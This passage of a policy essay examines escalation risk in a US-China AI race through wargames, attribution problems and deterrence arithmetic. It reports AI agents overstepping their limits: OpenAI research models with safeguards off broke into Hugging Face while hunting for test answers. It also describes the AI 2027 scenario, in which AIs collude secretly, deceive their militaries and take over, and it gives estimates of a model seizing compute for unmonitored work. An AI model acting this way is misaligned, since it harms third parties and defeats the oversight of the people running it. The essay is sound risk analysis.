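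Players face no real consequences, but that doesn't necessarily make them more aggressive than leaders would be. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people with expert knowledge of AI, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often very concerned about AI risk. Such people might be more willing than a president or general secretary to compromise for the sake of safety. They attacked each other anyway, which makes the result somewhat more worrying.

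### Whose idea of China?

The in-person games took place in Britain, the United States, Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore, but not in China, and the players came mainly from Europe and the United States. They usually portrayed the Chinese government as consistent, sensible and at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles and that confidence in a role didn't guarantee accuracy. Even Americans found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties, so their portrayals of Chinese leaders are unlikely to be very reliable.

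The Chinese teams' attacks show what Westerners think they would do in China's position, which affects the estimate of how dangerous a losing China would be. Chinese leaders might be more cautious about war than the players assumed, or care less about AI and more about Taiwan. Nobody plays China in RAND's cabinet exercises, but the script still contains its writer's assumptions. CSIS used an AI agent for the Chinese side in Red Kraken, but an agent trained on past Chinese cyber operations has no past attack on a rival's AGI project to learn from.

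### Facilitators and prompts

The facilitator's judgement can create a pattern that later looks like a finding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that nationalising AI companies is easier for China than for the United States, but they also explain that an American team has to pass extra tests, which stand for opposition in Congress or lawsuits from the company. That is probably a reasonable view of the two countries, but the players didn't discover it. The scoring similarly explains why players were eager to build up military and hacking power, since high scores in those areas can help a team win.

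The three facilitators acknowledge that they designed the game, ran it, supplied the recollections and wrote the paper. As precautions, a fourth author who hadn't run any of the games led the review, and each facilitator wrote down his own answers before they compared them. But they had already been exchanging experiences for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. They want other teams to build and run similar games so that people can compare the results.

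They also defend the small number of teams. In early versions of the game they added others, and found that teams made little difference if they had neither advanced AI nor power over the companies that had it. This seems a fair answer for most countries, but it is less convincing for Taiwan, which makes the chips that players went to war over.

RAND's prompts create a different problem because they begin with a crisis and a list of options, which encourages players to choose one of them. Players would find it strange to spend two hours discussing LING MAO and then recommend that the president do nothing. Unlike the players, real advisers would have other business, weeks of earlier briefings and perhaps colleagues who had seen similar alarms come to nothing.

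RAND uses the exercises mainly to find out what governments would need in a crisis, such as better intelligence and plans prepared in advance, and doesn't present them as forecasts. Rich Girven, one of RAND's authors, describes them as a growing body of evidence about how people reason when technology moves faster than their understanding of it. If six groups of experienced people all find that they can't judge a rival's AI, a real cabinet would probably have the same difficulty. The exercises are much weaker evidence that a real cabinet would also choose sabotage.

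### The missing counts

RAND reports what "participants" said in Two Moonshots without giving numbers, and the account of Cyber Surprise refers to "many" and "several". According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, games about economic and social crises on the same platform usually had 10 to 16 players. If the Cyber Surprise sessions were similar in size, about 80 people took part, and "several" could mean anywhere from three to 20 of them.

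Even exact numbers would leave a lot of doubt. People in a meeting influence one another, so 80 players in six groups might amount to little more than six independent answers. Suppose that all six groups had recommended sabotage. If only 60% of such groups would normally do so, the chance of getting six out of six is still

$$0.6^6 \approx 5\%$$

A unanimous result would therefore suggest that most groups of this kind favour sabotage, but it couldn't show that nearly all of them do.

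The 43 games of Intelligence Rising are enough for useful statistics. After each one, the facilitators were supposed to fill in a form about the main events and rate eleven themes, including military action and espionage, but they did so for only 17 games. For most of the others they relied on memory, although they had also written reports for clients after about a quarter of all the games. A game that ends in nuclear war is easier to remember than one that ends in negotiation, so their impressions may exaggerate how often players attacked.

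Experimental wargames can avoid some of these weaknesses. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes Tantalus, a deterrence game designed to collect data from large numbers of players. Each player chooses an action before learning of any threats from the others, so researchers can see what the player originally intended to do. A version about AI could record whether a player planned to sabotage a rival's data centre and whether the threat of retaliation changed that plan. It would have simpler rules and less discussion than a RAND meeting, but its results would be much easier to count.

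### Patterns that recur

| Exercise | Games | Who decides what China does | What the players did or advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Players, mostly from Europe and the United States | Very often stole AI; the losing side attacked in "quite a few" games |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | RAND | Disagreed about whether to counter China, speed up American AI or seek an understanding |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | RAND | Many favoured sabotage, and some suggested acquiring the Chinese model |
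| Societal Warfare | 7 | RAND | Struggled to find a strong and timely response to attacks on American AI sites |

Fear of permanent defeat appears in three of these exercises, each time with a greater willingness to take risks. Two Moonshots is probably the best evidence for the connection, because players had to decide for themselves whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, and those who thought it would gave more aggressive advice. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the rules guarantee that the most advanced AI will transform the world, and in Cyber Surprise the players can see their own advantage disappearing.

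Players in both Intelligence Rising and Cyber Surprise were also interested in stealing the rival's AI. This fits the theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, but that scenario isn't independent evidence, because its writers drew on their own tabletop exercises. If players repeatedly stole models in those exercises, the theft in the story may reflect that.

The people behind the games also have much in common. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* pools 26 games, including some runs of Cyber Surprise, and lists donors such as Longview and Coefficient Giving, which also fund other work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Even so, designers and players who already expect AI to be dangerous and decisive will tend to produce games in which it is. Agreement between games would be more persuasive if the people behind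 them doubted that AI would be either.

Other patterns each come from a single game. Players talked about using access before losing it in Cyber Surprise, where the scenario took that access away. Intelligence Rising produced the invasions of Taiwan for its chip factories, the use of nuclear weapons, the unusually careful Chinese government, and the physical attacks on a rival that players chose for themselves. In Societal Warfare, RAND proposed the physical attacks, and players in Cyber Surprise argued for hacking and spying. The evidence that a losing government would bomb its rival's AI project therefore comes mainly from Intelligence Rising, in which a turn lasts two years and players don't bear the consequences of the war that follows.

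## Whether the victim would know who attacked

The players in Cyber Surprise had to advise a president without being sure that Beijing was behind the attacks on American networks, but they knew that someone had attacked. An AI company might not know it had been attacked, because stealing a model leaves the original in place, and a fault that a saboteur hides in a training run can look like a mistake by the staff.

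In *AI 2027*, the Americans identify the thief of Agent-2 almost immediately. The security experts polled for the scenario were less confident that this would happen. In a real attack in July 2026, the victim, Hugging Face, detected the intruder within days but learned who it was only when the attacker got in touch.

### Four separate questions

A victim has to notice that something is wrong, recognise it as an attack, identify the attacker, and prove the case well enough to act. Which of these it can do depends partly on the kind of attack. A missile strike is obviously an attack. A company may never notice a theft, but if it does, the theft is easy to recognise, since terabytes of data rarely leave a data centre by mistake. A sabotaged company notices disappointing results but may not realise that anyone caused them.

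The depictions make quite different assumptions about how far the victim gets:

| Depiction | Notices | Recognises an attack | Names the attacker | Has enough proof to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Agent-2 | Almost at once | Yes | Yes, China | Yes, the President retaliates |
| Theft of Agent-4, in the scenario with more companies | Sees only China's sudden progress | No | No | No |
| Hidden sabotage in *AI 2027* | Sees only slower research | Not while the fault stays hidden | No | No |
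| Cyber Surprise | At once | Yes | Probably Beijing | Uncertain |

OpenBrain misses the theft of Agent-4 because Agent-4 itself is helping the thieves.

### How soon anyone would notice a theft

In *AI 2027*, the signs that a state stole Agent-2 are "unmistakable". But evidence of great skill and a large budget would only narrow the suspects to a handful of governments, and in the story Russia also tries to steal the model. The Americans would need other evidence to name China, such as an intercepted message or a captured spy. The President attacks DeepCent within weeks, so he must believe he has such evidence.

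Dean asked the ten participants in his smaller poll about a state stealing a leading American model's weights in 2027. On average, they gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out in under a month. Dean raised this figure slightly because he expected officials to be watching the companies more closely by then. He assumed that the government would find out within four weeks, and the story is even more optimistic about detection.

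With so few participants, one person who answered 80% instead of 20% would raise the average by six points. The question also covered only whether the government would learn of the theft. If it then had an 80% chance of naming the right country, and an 80% chance of proving the case well enough to act, the chance of managing all this within a month would be

$$0.47 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 30\%$$

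Both 80% figures are invented, but even with generous guesses, quick retaliation against the actual attacker is less likely than not. A late discovery, like those in Intelligence Rising, would help China, which could use Agent-2 for longer before OpenBrain tightened its security.

### Why sabotage can pass for bad luck

Training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips, mislabelled data or a bug in new code. Researchers also try many ideas that don't work. Dean's 3% slowdown for April 2027 is about one lost day a month, which a project could easily attribute to bad luck.

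Investigators who do look for sabotage will mostly find accidents as long as sabotage is rare. Suppose that saboteurs cause 2% of a company's failed runs. A suspicious sign, such as an unexplained change to the training data, appears in 90% of the sabotaged runs and 10% of the others. The chance that a failed run with this sign was sabotaged is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 16\%$$

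About five in six of these alarms would be false. If saboteurs caused 20% of the failures, the same sign would mean sabotage 69% of the time. The evidence from the run is the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on how much sabotage investigators already expect. A company that has just lost its best model to China might greatly overestimate it and blame China for the company's own mistakes.

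Dean expects saboteurs to stop hiding later in the race. Their attacks would then be easy to recognise, and each government would probably assume that the other was responsible. Another country or a criminal group could take advantage of that assumption.

An AI company may also have to suspect its own AI. Dean estimates that if OpenBrain's best model tried to take over enough computers to run unmonitored work, its chance of success would be 1% in December 2026, 30% in August 2027 and 80% in December 2027. If computing power went missing at OpenBrain in late 2027, the culprit could be foreign hackers or the company's own model.

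### An attack without an author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise built around this uncertainty. Players again act as the president's senior advisers. A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players learn only a week later in the story that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

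All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, and their advice depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so if it wrongly blamed China, it might lose the partner it needed most.

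Players therefore also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

Such measures need little proof because a mistake about the culprit does little harm. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting against the right culprit, $W$ the harm of acting against the wrong one, and $p$ the chance that the accusation is correct. Acting is worthwhile if

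$$p > \frac{W}{B+W}$$

If a mistaken military strike would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would do good, leaders should be at least 90% sure who attacked before ordering it. If a mistaken diplomatic protest would do a quarter as much harm as a correct one would do good, 20% is enough. When a measure suits any culprit, a mistake about who attacked would do almost no harm, so leaders need almost no confidence before taking it.

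The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive responses. They also wanted to know who owned an AI agent and whether its attack was deliberate or accidental, which the government might not be able to find out quickly. Identifying the owner wouldn't show whether the attack was deliberate, since an agent can act in ways its owner never intended.

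The exercise is weaker evidence about an attack on an AI project, because its target was public infrastructure. With 26 people dead, the players knew from the start that something was badly wrong. An AI company could take months to discover sabotage, and might then keep quiet to avoid alarming its investors. But it would have fewer plausible attackers to consider, since few groups gain by slowing down one particular AI company. In the exercise, a facilitator also told the players after a week who was responsible, and a real government would not have that help.

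Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One of the four groups consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

### When the intelligence agencies aren't sure

CSIS ran three wargames in which the agencies had different levels of confidence about who the attacker was. The players, senior experts from government, industry and research, acted as a cabinet, as RAND's players did. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, September 2025) reports that the players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was responsible.

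In the Russian game, a cyberattack cuts off electricity and heating in midwinter, and a few people die as an indirect result. One private security firm is highly confident that the Russian government did it, a second blames activist hackers, and the National Security Agency hasn't decided. Some players wanted to accuse Moscow anyway, because waiting too long might invite more attacks. Others thought the United States could do little until it was certain, and some doubted that allies would support the use of force without proof.

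The agencies aren't sure who attacked in the Chinese game either. Someone poisons thousands of people through a water plant in Chicago while China is cutting off Taiwan. The players worried less about who was responsible, apparently because the timing made China the obvious suspect, but at least one still thought it was too early to respond.

If a leading US AI company were attacked during a race with China, China might seem the obvious culprit. Motive and timing are evidence, but they are also the easiest evidence for a third party to exploit, because it only has to attack at the right time.

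In the Iranian game, the agencies are highly confident, and the players wanted to retaliate at once. But that attack also destroys the Hoover Dam and kills thousands of people, and Iran is a much weaker opponent than Russia or China. Any of these differences could explain the faster response. Harding and colleagues want to run more games that change one factor at a time.

Most players in the CSIS games said the attacker's intent didn't matter, while RAND's players wanted to know whether the attack was an accident. They may have disagreed because the scripts differed. The suspects in the CSIS games were mostly governments, which could be expected to foresee that people would die. RAND's players had to consider an AI that nobody had ordered to attack.

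### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 such an attack happened. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some of their safeguards switched off, and were looking for the answers. The dates below come mainly from the technical report by OpenAI:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Traces an alert to an ExploitGym test but lets the test continue |
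| 5 July | | Finds that someone or something has taken over an internal server, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | | Resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents break into its systems | Doesn't notice |
| 16 July | Announces the intrusion | |
| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data are safe |
| 19 July | | Gets an alert about its own network |
| 20 July | Compares evidence with OpenAI | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
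| 21 July | | Tells the public |

Hugging Face did well to detect and identify the attack. Its AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion, and other AI tools then reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). But so many events over a weekend made the attack very conspicuous. A patient saboteur would do much less and might stay hidden for much longer.

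By 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not which model the agent used or who was running it. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reported that the company suspected either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, since most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released, and OpenAI itself had switched off the safeguards.

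The two companies identified the attacker by comparing what they had found. OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI without help, but a server's name doesn't prove that its owner is the attacker, since hackers often work through other people's machines. These agents did so too, and some of their traces led to uninvolved customers of other companies.

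For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI didn't know that it was the attacker. Scenario writers usually assume that the attacker knows what it has done and decides whether to admit it. But a company or government whose AI agents carried out an attack could honestly deny it because it didn't know they had done it.

More detailed public evidence came five weeks later, on 26 August, when OpenAI published its 37-page report and METR and the research firm Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked for the analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the warnings of late June and 5 July, which matter for judging whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents earlier.

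### How long it takes to accuse a state

Hugging Face learned the attacker's name about nine days after the break-in began, with the attacker's help. A state that has ordered an attack is unlikely to help the victim identify who was responsible.

A spying campaign that began in mid-September 2025 offers a rough comparison. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 companies and government agencies, and a few of the attempts succeeded. About two months after the campaign began, Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind it. No independent agency had confirmed the claim at the time, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on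 AI risk, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the attackers.

Anthropic also had records that most victims lack, because the hackers were using its own product. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines leaves no such records with an AI company. A model's country of origin is weak evidence of the attacker's nationality, since the alleged Chinese hackers in this case used an American model.

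The skill shown in an attack may also soon reveal less about who carried it out. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited experts who said in late July that open models, especially Chinese ones, were only months away from repeating what OpenAI's models had done. If so, a criminal group might be able to carry out an attack that looks like the work of a state. The signs that *AI 2027* calls "unmistakable" would then be weaker evidence of a state attack.

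Official accusations can take much longer. When American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, the copying had gone on for nearly two years, although the agencies may have known about much of it long before then. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, points out that publicly accusing an attacker is a political problem as well as a technical one. A government may not want a confrontation at the time, or may have to expose a spy to prove its case.

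Even two months would be very slow in the late stages of *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent in August 2027 is only two months.

### If the victim were a Chinese laboratory

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had carried out the attack. "This would be an international crisis", he wrote. An American model attacking a Chinese target might be more likely, because the models with the strongest hacking skills are mostly American.

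If OpenAI's agents had broken into DeepSeek instead of Hugging Face, DeepSeek's engineers might also have found the name of an OpenAI server in their records. Unlike Hugging Face, they would have had an obvious reason to believe that OpenAI was responsible. If Beijing had complained on 17 July, OpenAI could have denied everything in good faith, then admitted on 21 July that the complaint was correct. Chinese officials would probably have seen the denial as a lie.

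Comparing evidence would also have been harder. Hugging Face and OpenAI did so within a day, but a Chinese laboratory might not want to show a foreign rival which of its passwords had leaked, and an American company might need its government's permission to reply. RAND's players wanted a private channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI, and such a channel would also be useful for comparing evidence.

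Beijing would find it hardest to establish that nobody had ordered the attack. Some of the evidence fits OpenAI's explanation, since the only customer content the agents read was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. But they also downloaded four private code repositories, which is the sort of thing a spy would take. Beijing would have to rely on OpenAI's records and on outside reviewers OpenAI had chosen.

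Western experts disagreed about how far people were to blame, even though both companies were American. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the AI appeared to have acted "all by itself", according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam replied that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards and told the models to attempt complex attacks. Chinese officials could accept every fact in OpenAI's account and still agree with Cools.

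Hugging Face reported the matter to American law enforcement. A Chinese laboratory would more likely turn to its own government, which would have to decide whether an American company had been careless or the United States had attacked. It could correctly identify the company whose agents broke in and still misjudge whether the US government had sent them.

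## How the victim responds and how far it goes

A government that believes it knows who attacked it must then decide how to respond. In the scenarios and exercises, victims hack back, move troops, plan strikes or struggle to agree on a response. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China come close to war but don't fight one. Whether that is believable depends partly on how likely hacking is to provoke military force, and partly on how much risk a country will accept when it expects to lose permanently.

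### Kinds of response

Retaliation in kind uses the same sort of attack at about the same scale. Escalation by degree uses the same method but does more harm or hits more targets. Escalation into another domain uses a different kind of action, for example when a country answers hacking by massing forces near Taiwan or putting its nuclear weapons on alert.

| What happened first | Response | Type |
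|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: China steals Agent-2 | American cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent | By degree |
| *AI 2027*: the theft and those cyberattacks | Both countries move forces around Taiwan | Another domain |
| *AI 2027*: American hacking of DeepCent | Chinese hacking of OpenBrain | In kind |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending: months of mutual hacking | The United States looks for ways to disrupt Tianwan's power and chip supplies | By degree |
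| Cyber Surprise: cyberattacks on American banks, factories and telephones | Players advise sabotaging China's AI | In kind |
| Societal Warfare: physical attacks on American AI sites | Players consider diplomatic, economic and cyber measures | Another domain, but milder |
| Intelligence Rising: a rival nears the most advanced AI | A cyberattack, and sometimes troops or nuclear weapons | Another domain |

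Some of these labels are debatable, and the two governments might not accept them either. An American president could see the attack on DeepCent as retaliation in kind, since both sides used hackers. But China only copied a model, while the United States tried to sabotage a project. If each side thinks its own response was proportionate and the other's wasn't, both will feel entitled to go further.

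The last row is different because nobody has attacked the attacker. The only provocation is that the rival is about to succeed.

### From theft to troop movements

In *AI 2027*, members of the Chinese Communist Party are already discussing in mid-2026 whether to blockade or invade Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips. After China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, American cyberattacks do little immediate harm, and both countries then reposition forces around the island. The AI Futures Project describes the repositioning as signalling, with each side trying to look serious.

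The danger grows in August, when China's leaders see how quickly they are falling behind. The doves suggest another attempt to steal the weights, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre. The hawks urge action against Taiwan, because TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. This is the most dangerous idea in the chain, and it is a response to falling behind that has little to do with American hacking. The hawks would have the same reason to cut off the chips if the United States had never touched DeepCent.

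A treaty could have relieved that fear, but Washington turns down the chance more than once. In August, American officials consider an arms control agreement but prefer to increase their lead, so China's overtures fail. In the ending where OpenBrain never slows down, China tries again in November, when DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary knows that the United States may soon be able to overthrow his government, and his own experts have frightened him with evidence that advanced AI may not obey its makers. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the President should not stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

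In the slowdown ending, the two sides are about level in December, so neither can refuse a deal on the grounds that it is winning. This time they fail to agree because neither wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts the technical methods for checking the other's compliance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection that checking is hard because civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Large data centres are easy to find, as the officials in *AI 2027* point out, but finding one doesn't show what its chips are doing.

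### How the endings avoid war

If OpenBrain keeps racing, the AIs prevent the war. In early 2028 the American Agent-5 and the Chinese DeepCent-2 secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both militaries give the AIs more and more control. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The governments accept, and in 2030 the successor kills almost everyone.

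The AIs have a clear motive for this peace, because they don't want to fight each other and would gain more by sharing the world. China's earlier restraint is harder to explain. Between the failed offer of November 2027 and the AIs' secret agreement a few months later, the General Secretary thinks he may lose his country and has nothing left to offer, yet he doesn't blockade Taiwan or attack a data centre.

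The response is similarly limited in the slowdown ending. By February 2028, American attacks and China's precautions against them are slowing DeepCent by 40%. China makes vague threats of war but doesn't carry them out when the President chooses to race, and the United States has superintelligence by April.

One fairly good explanation is that China's leaders may still hope to win, because in February DeepCent's progress multiplier is 150 to OpenBrain's 200, and this hope gives them less reason to attack. But they also fear that America's advantage in computing power will soon make its lead impossible to close, which should push them to act early.

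The way the scenario was written probably explains part of the restraint. The scenario says its first ending was written with no particular outcome in mind, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful path as well, and a war over Taiwan in December would have spoiled that.

Even the first method is likely to leave out wars. If the chance of war was 5% in each of the 14 months from the theft to April 2028, peace would be by far the likeliest outcome in every one of them. The chance of getting through all 14 would be

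$$0.95^{14} \approx 49\%$$

If war had a 5% chance of starting each month, it would be slightly more likely than not to start within 14 months. A writer who chose the most likely event each month would still never include it. The 5% is invented, but the same problem affects any scenario built one step at a time. The absence of war in *AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence that its authors considered war unlikely.

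### Why hacking might not lead to force

The case for expecting restraint can be put in four steps:

1. Hacking seldom does lasting damage, so the victim repairs its systems and has little left to avenge.
2. Doubt about who attacked gives leaders a reason to wait.
3. The victim can respond in milder ways, such as hacking back, imposing sanctions or making a public accusation.
4. Leaders dread war, so they choose one of those unless the damage is very great.

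The first step has the most precedent. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of cyber operations in conflicts and finds that their effects were mostly limited. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers tried to cripple communications and energy supplies, but Ukraine recovered quickly. Hacking had more effect where the attacker was far stronger, as in Russia's 2008 war with Georgia and the American operation in Venezuela, when Caracas briefly lost power. Even in those cases, it only supported the troops who decided the outcome.

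These cases provide little evidence about whether hacking starts wars, since in each of them one country was already sending in its forces. Stuxnet, the malicious software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, is a closer match. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It sabotaged a project that Iran's government valued very highly, and Iran didn't go to war over it. But Iran was much weaker than the suspected attackers. China is a nuclear power, and an American president whose leading AI project had been wrecked would have many more ways to retaliate than Iran did.

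The wargames by Harding and colleagues support the second and fourth steps, since doubt about the culprit slowed players down and mass deaths made them want to retaliate at once. Hacking isn't safe in itself, because restraint appears to depend on modest damage and some doubt about the culprit, and a successful attack on a leading AI project might involve neither.

### Why a losing state might take the risk

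Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out the opposing case as a criticism of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. They take over two assumptions from those people without defending them, and argue that the same assumptions make a race very dangerous. Their reasoning about war runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, which means that it can defeat even a nuclear-armed rival.
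2. Governments understand this and care most about their own survival.
3. A government that expects to lose the race will therefore see the rival's project as a threat to its existence.
4. An all-out nuclear war would be just as bad for it, but a limited attack with hackers, conventional weapons or perhaps small nuclear weapons might lead only to a limited war.
5. If such an attack could remove the rival's lead in time, it may be the better gamble.

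Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The losing government might not realise how much superintelligence matters, might not know about the project, or might believe it can still win. The second is unlikely because a leading AI project is so large. In *AI 2027*, the first no longer applies by August 2027, when both governments understand what is happening.

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the Perry World House and RAND collection, rejects the first premise. He doubts that AI could enable a first strike that reliably destroyed a well-prepared country's nuclear weapons. Nobody could test such a strike in advance, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, isolated networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. He also thinks a perfect defence against nuclear attack is unachievable. If he is right, a country that loses the AI race can still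 deter an invasion, so it has no need to gamble.

Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible. Miles Brundage likewise warns that a state which thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Fearon's argument would therefore help prevent war only if leaders believed it.

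Some arithmetic shows how much the stakes matter. As before, $p$ is the chance that the rival gains a lasting advantage, $s$ the share of that danger an attack removes, and $L$ the loss if the advantage comes. If the main cost of attacking is a chance $w$ of a major war that would do harm $W$, the attack is worthwhile when

$$w < p \times s \times \frac{L}{W}$$

If $p$ is 60% and $s$ is a quarter, a government that thinks defeat would be as bad as a major war should accept up to a 15% risk of one. In an ordinary dispute, where the loss might be a hundredth as bad as a war, the same government should accept only 0.15%. In the first case, a leader who gave Fearon a 90% chance of being right would cut $p$ to 6% but should still accept a 1.5% risk, ten times the level in an ordinary dispute. These numbers are made up, but they show that fear of defeat can justify a higher risk of war even when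 a leader thinks the fear is probably unfounded.

The fourth premise looks weakest. An attacker has to hope that the victim will keep the war limited. But if both governments believe that superintelligence decides everything, the victim has just lost what it values most and may fear that another attack will destroy what remains. The belief that makes the attack tempting also makes a mild response less likely. A careful government should therefore raise its estimate of $w$.

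### Does the old evidence carry over?

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about low-stakes disputes. Even if a hundred serious cyber disputes had passed without a war, the true rate at which such disputes lead to war could still be as high as 3%, because a hundred is a small sample. More importantly, none of them would have involved a project that both sides thought would settle their rivalry.

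Some of the old evidence should still apply. Leaders will fear nuclear war as much as before, they will often be unsure who attacked, and they will still have milder ways to respond. The idea that victims recover seems least likely to carry over. A city is roughly where it was before once power returns after a blackout, but an AI company that repairs a sabotaged training run doesn't get the lost months back, and in a close race those months may be its whole lead.

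Bahrami and colleagues think AI will also make recovery harder in general. They suggest comparing how fast attacks do damage with how fast the victim repairs it. If hackers cause three faults a week and engineers fix two, ten faults remain after ten weeks, and the backlog keeps growing. Damage that engineers could easily have repaired then becomes permanent in practice. Such attacks would resemble bombing much more than a single blackout does. However, victims can use AI to speed up repairs too. Both lead authors work at companies with an interest in AI security, Dreadnode and Cisco.

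American nuclear policy already leaves some room for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. In 2022 the United States declined to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage". An attacker therefore can't count on a conflict that begins with hacking staying non-nuclear, though the policy doesn't mean the United States would answer a hacked data centre with a nuclear strike.

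The evidence from ordinary disputes therefore fits the early part of *AI 2027* quite well. Dean estimates that the United States slows DeepCent by only 2% to 3% until the spring of 2027, and a war over that would be surprising. Moving ships and aircraft around Taiwan is a threat, but well short of using force. By February 2028, in the slowdown ending, the figure is 40% and China fears that it will lose permanently. From then on, history gives little reason to be confident that peace would hold.

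### The incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. China confirmed both plans the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical, though the American one uses President Trump's preferred term for the subject, "super intelligence".

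Neither statement defined an incident. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* were thinking mainly of accidents. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested that a government give notice when an autonomous AI agent breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included deliberate attacks that use AI, and said the leaders themselves should contact each other quickly if an incident affected the control of nuclear weapons.

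The channel could help most in a case like the attack on Hugging Face but with a Chinese victim. Washington could tell Beijing that a company's agents had gone astray, perhaps before Chinese officials decided that the attack was an act of war. But Washington would have to know this itself, and OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Triolo points out that both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments.

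Beijing would also have to believe the message. A government that had ordered the attack would call it an accident too, so the claim alone shouldn't change anyone's mind. Evidence might. If Chinese officials think there is a 60% chance that the attack was deliberate, and Washington then hands over detailed records that an innocent government would supply 80% of the time and a guilty one could fake 20% of the time, the chance that it was deliberate falls to

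$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 27\%$$

The channel's usefulness will probably depend on how much the two sides use it to send records as well as reassurances. Triolo thinks its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Concern about protecting that information may discourage the two sides from sending records.

The channel would change much less about deliberate sabotage. A government that is secretly poisoning a rival's training data won't report itself. Once the victim found out, the attacker could use the channel to promise no more attacks, which would support the claim behind MAIM that limited sabotage stays limited. But the victim would have little reason to trust a promise from the country that had just attacked it. The channel also wouldn't ease the fear of permanent defeat, because a warning system for accidents doesn't affect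 who is ahead.

### What has happened since September

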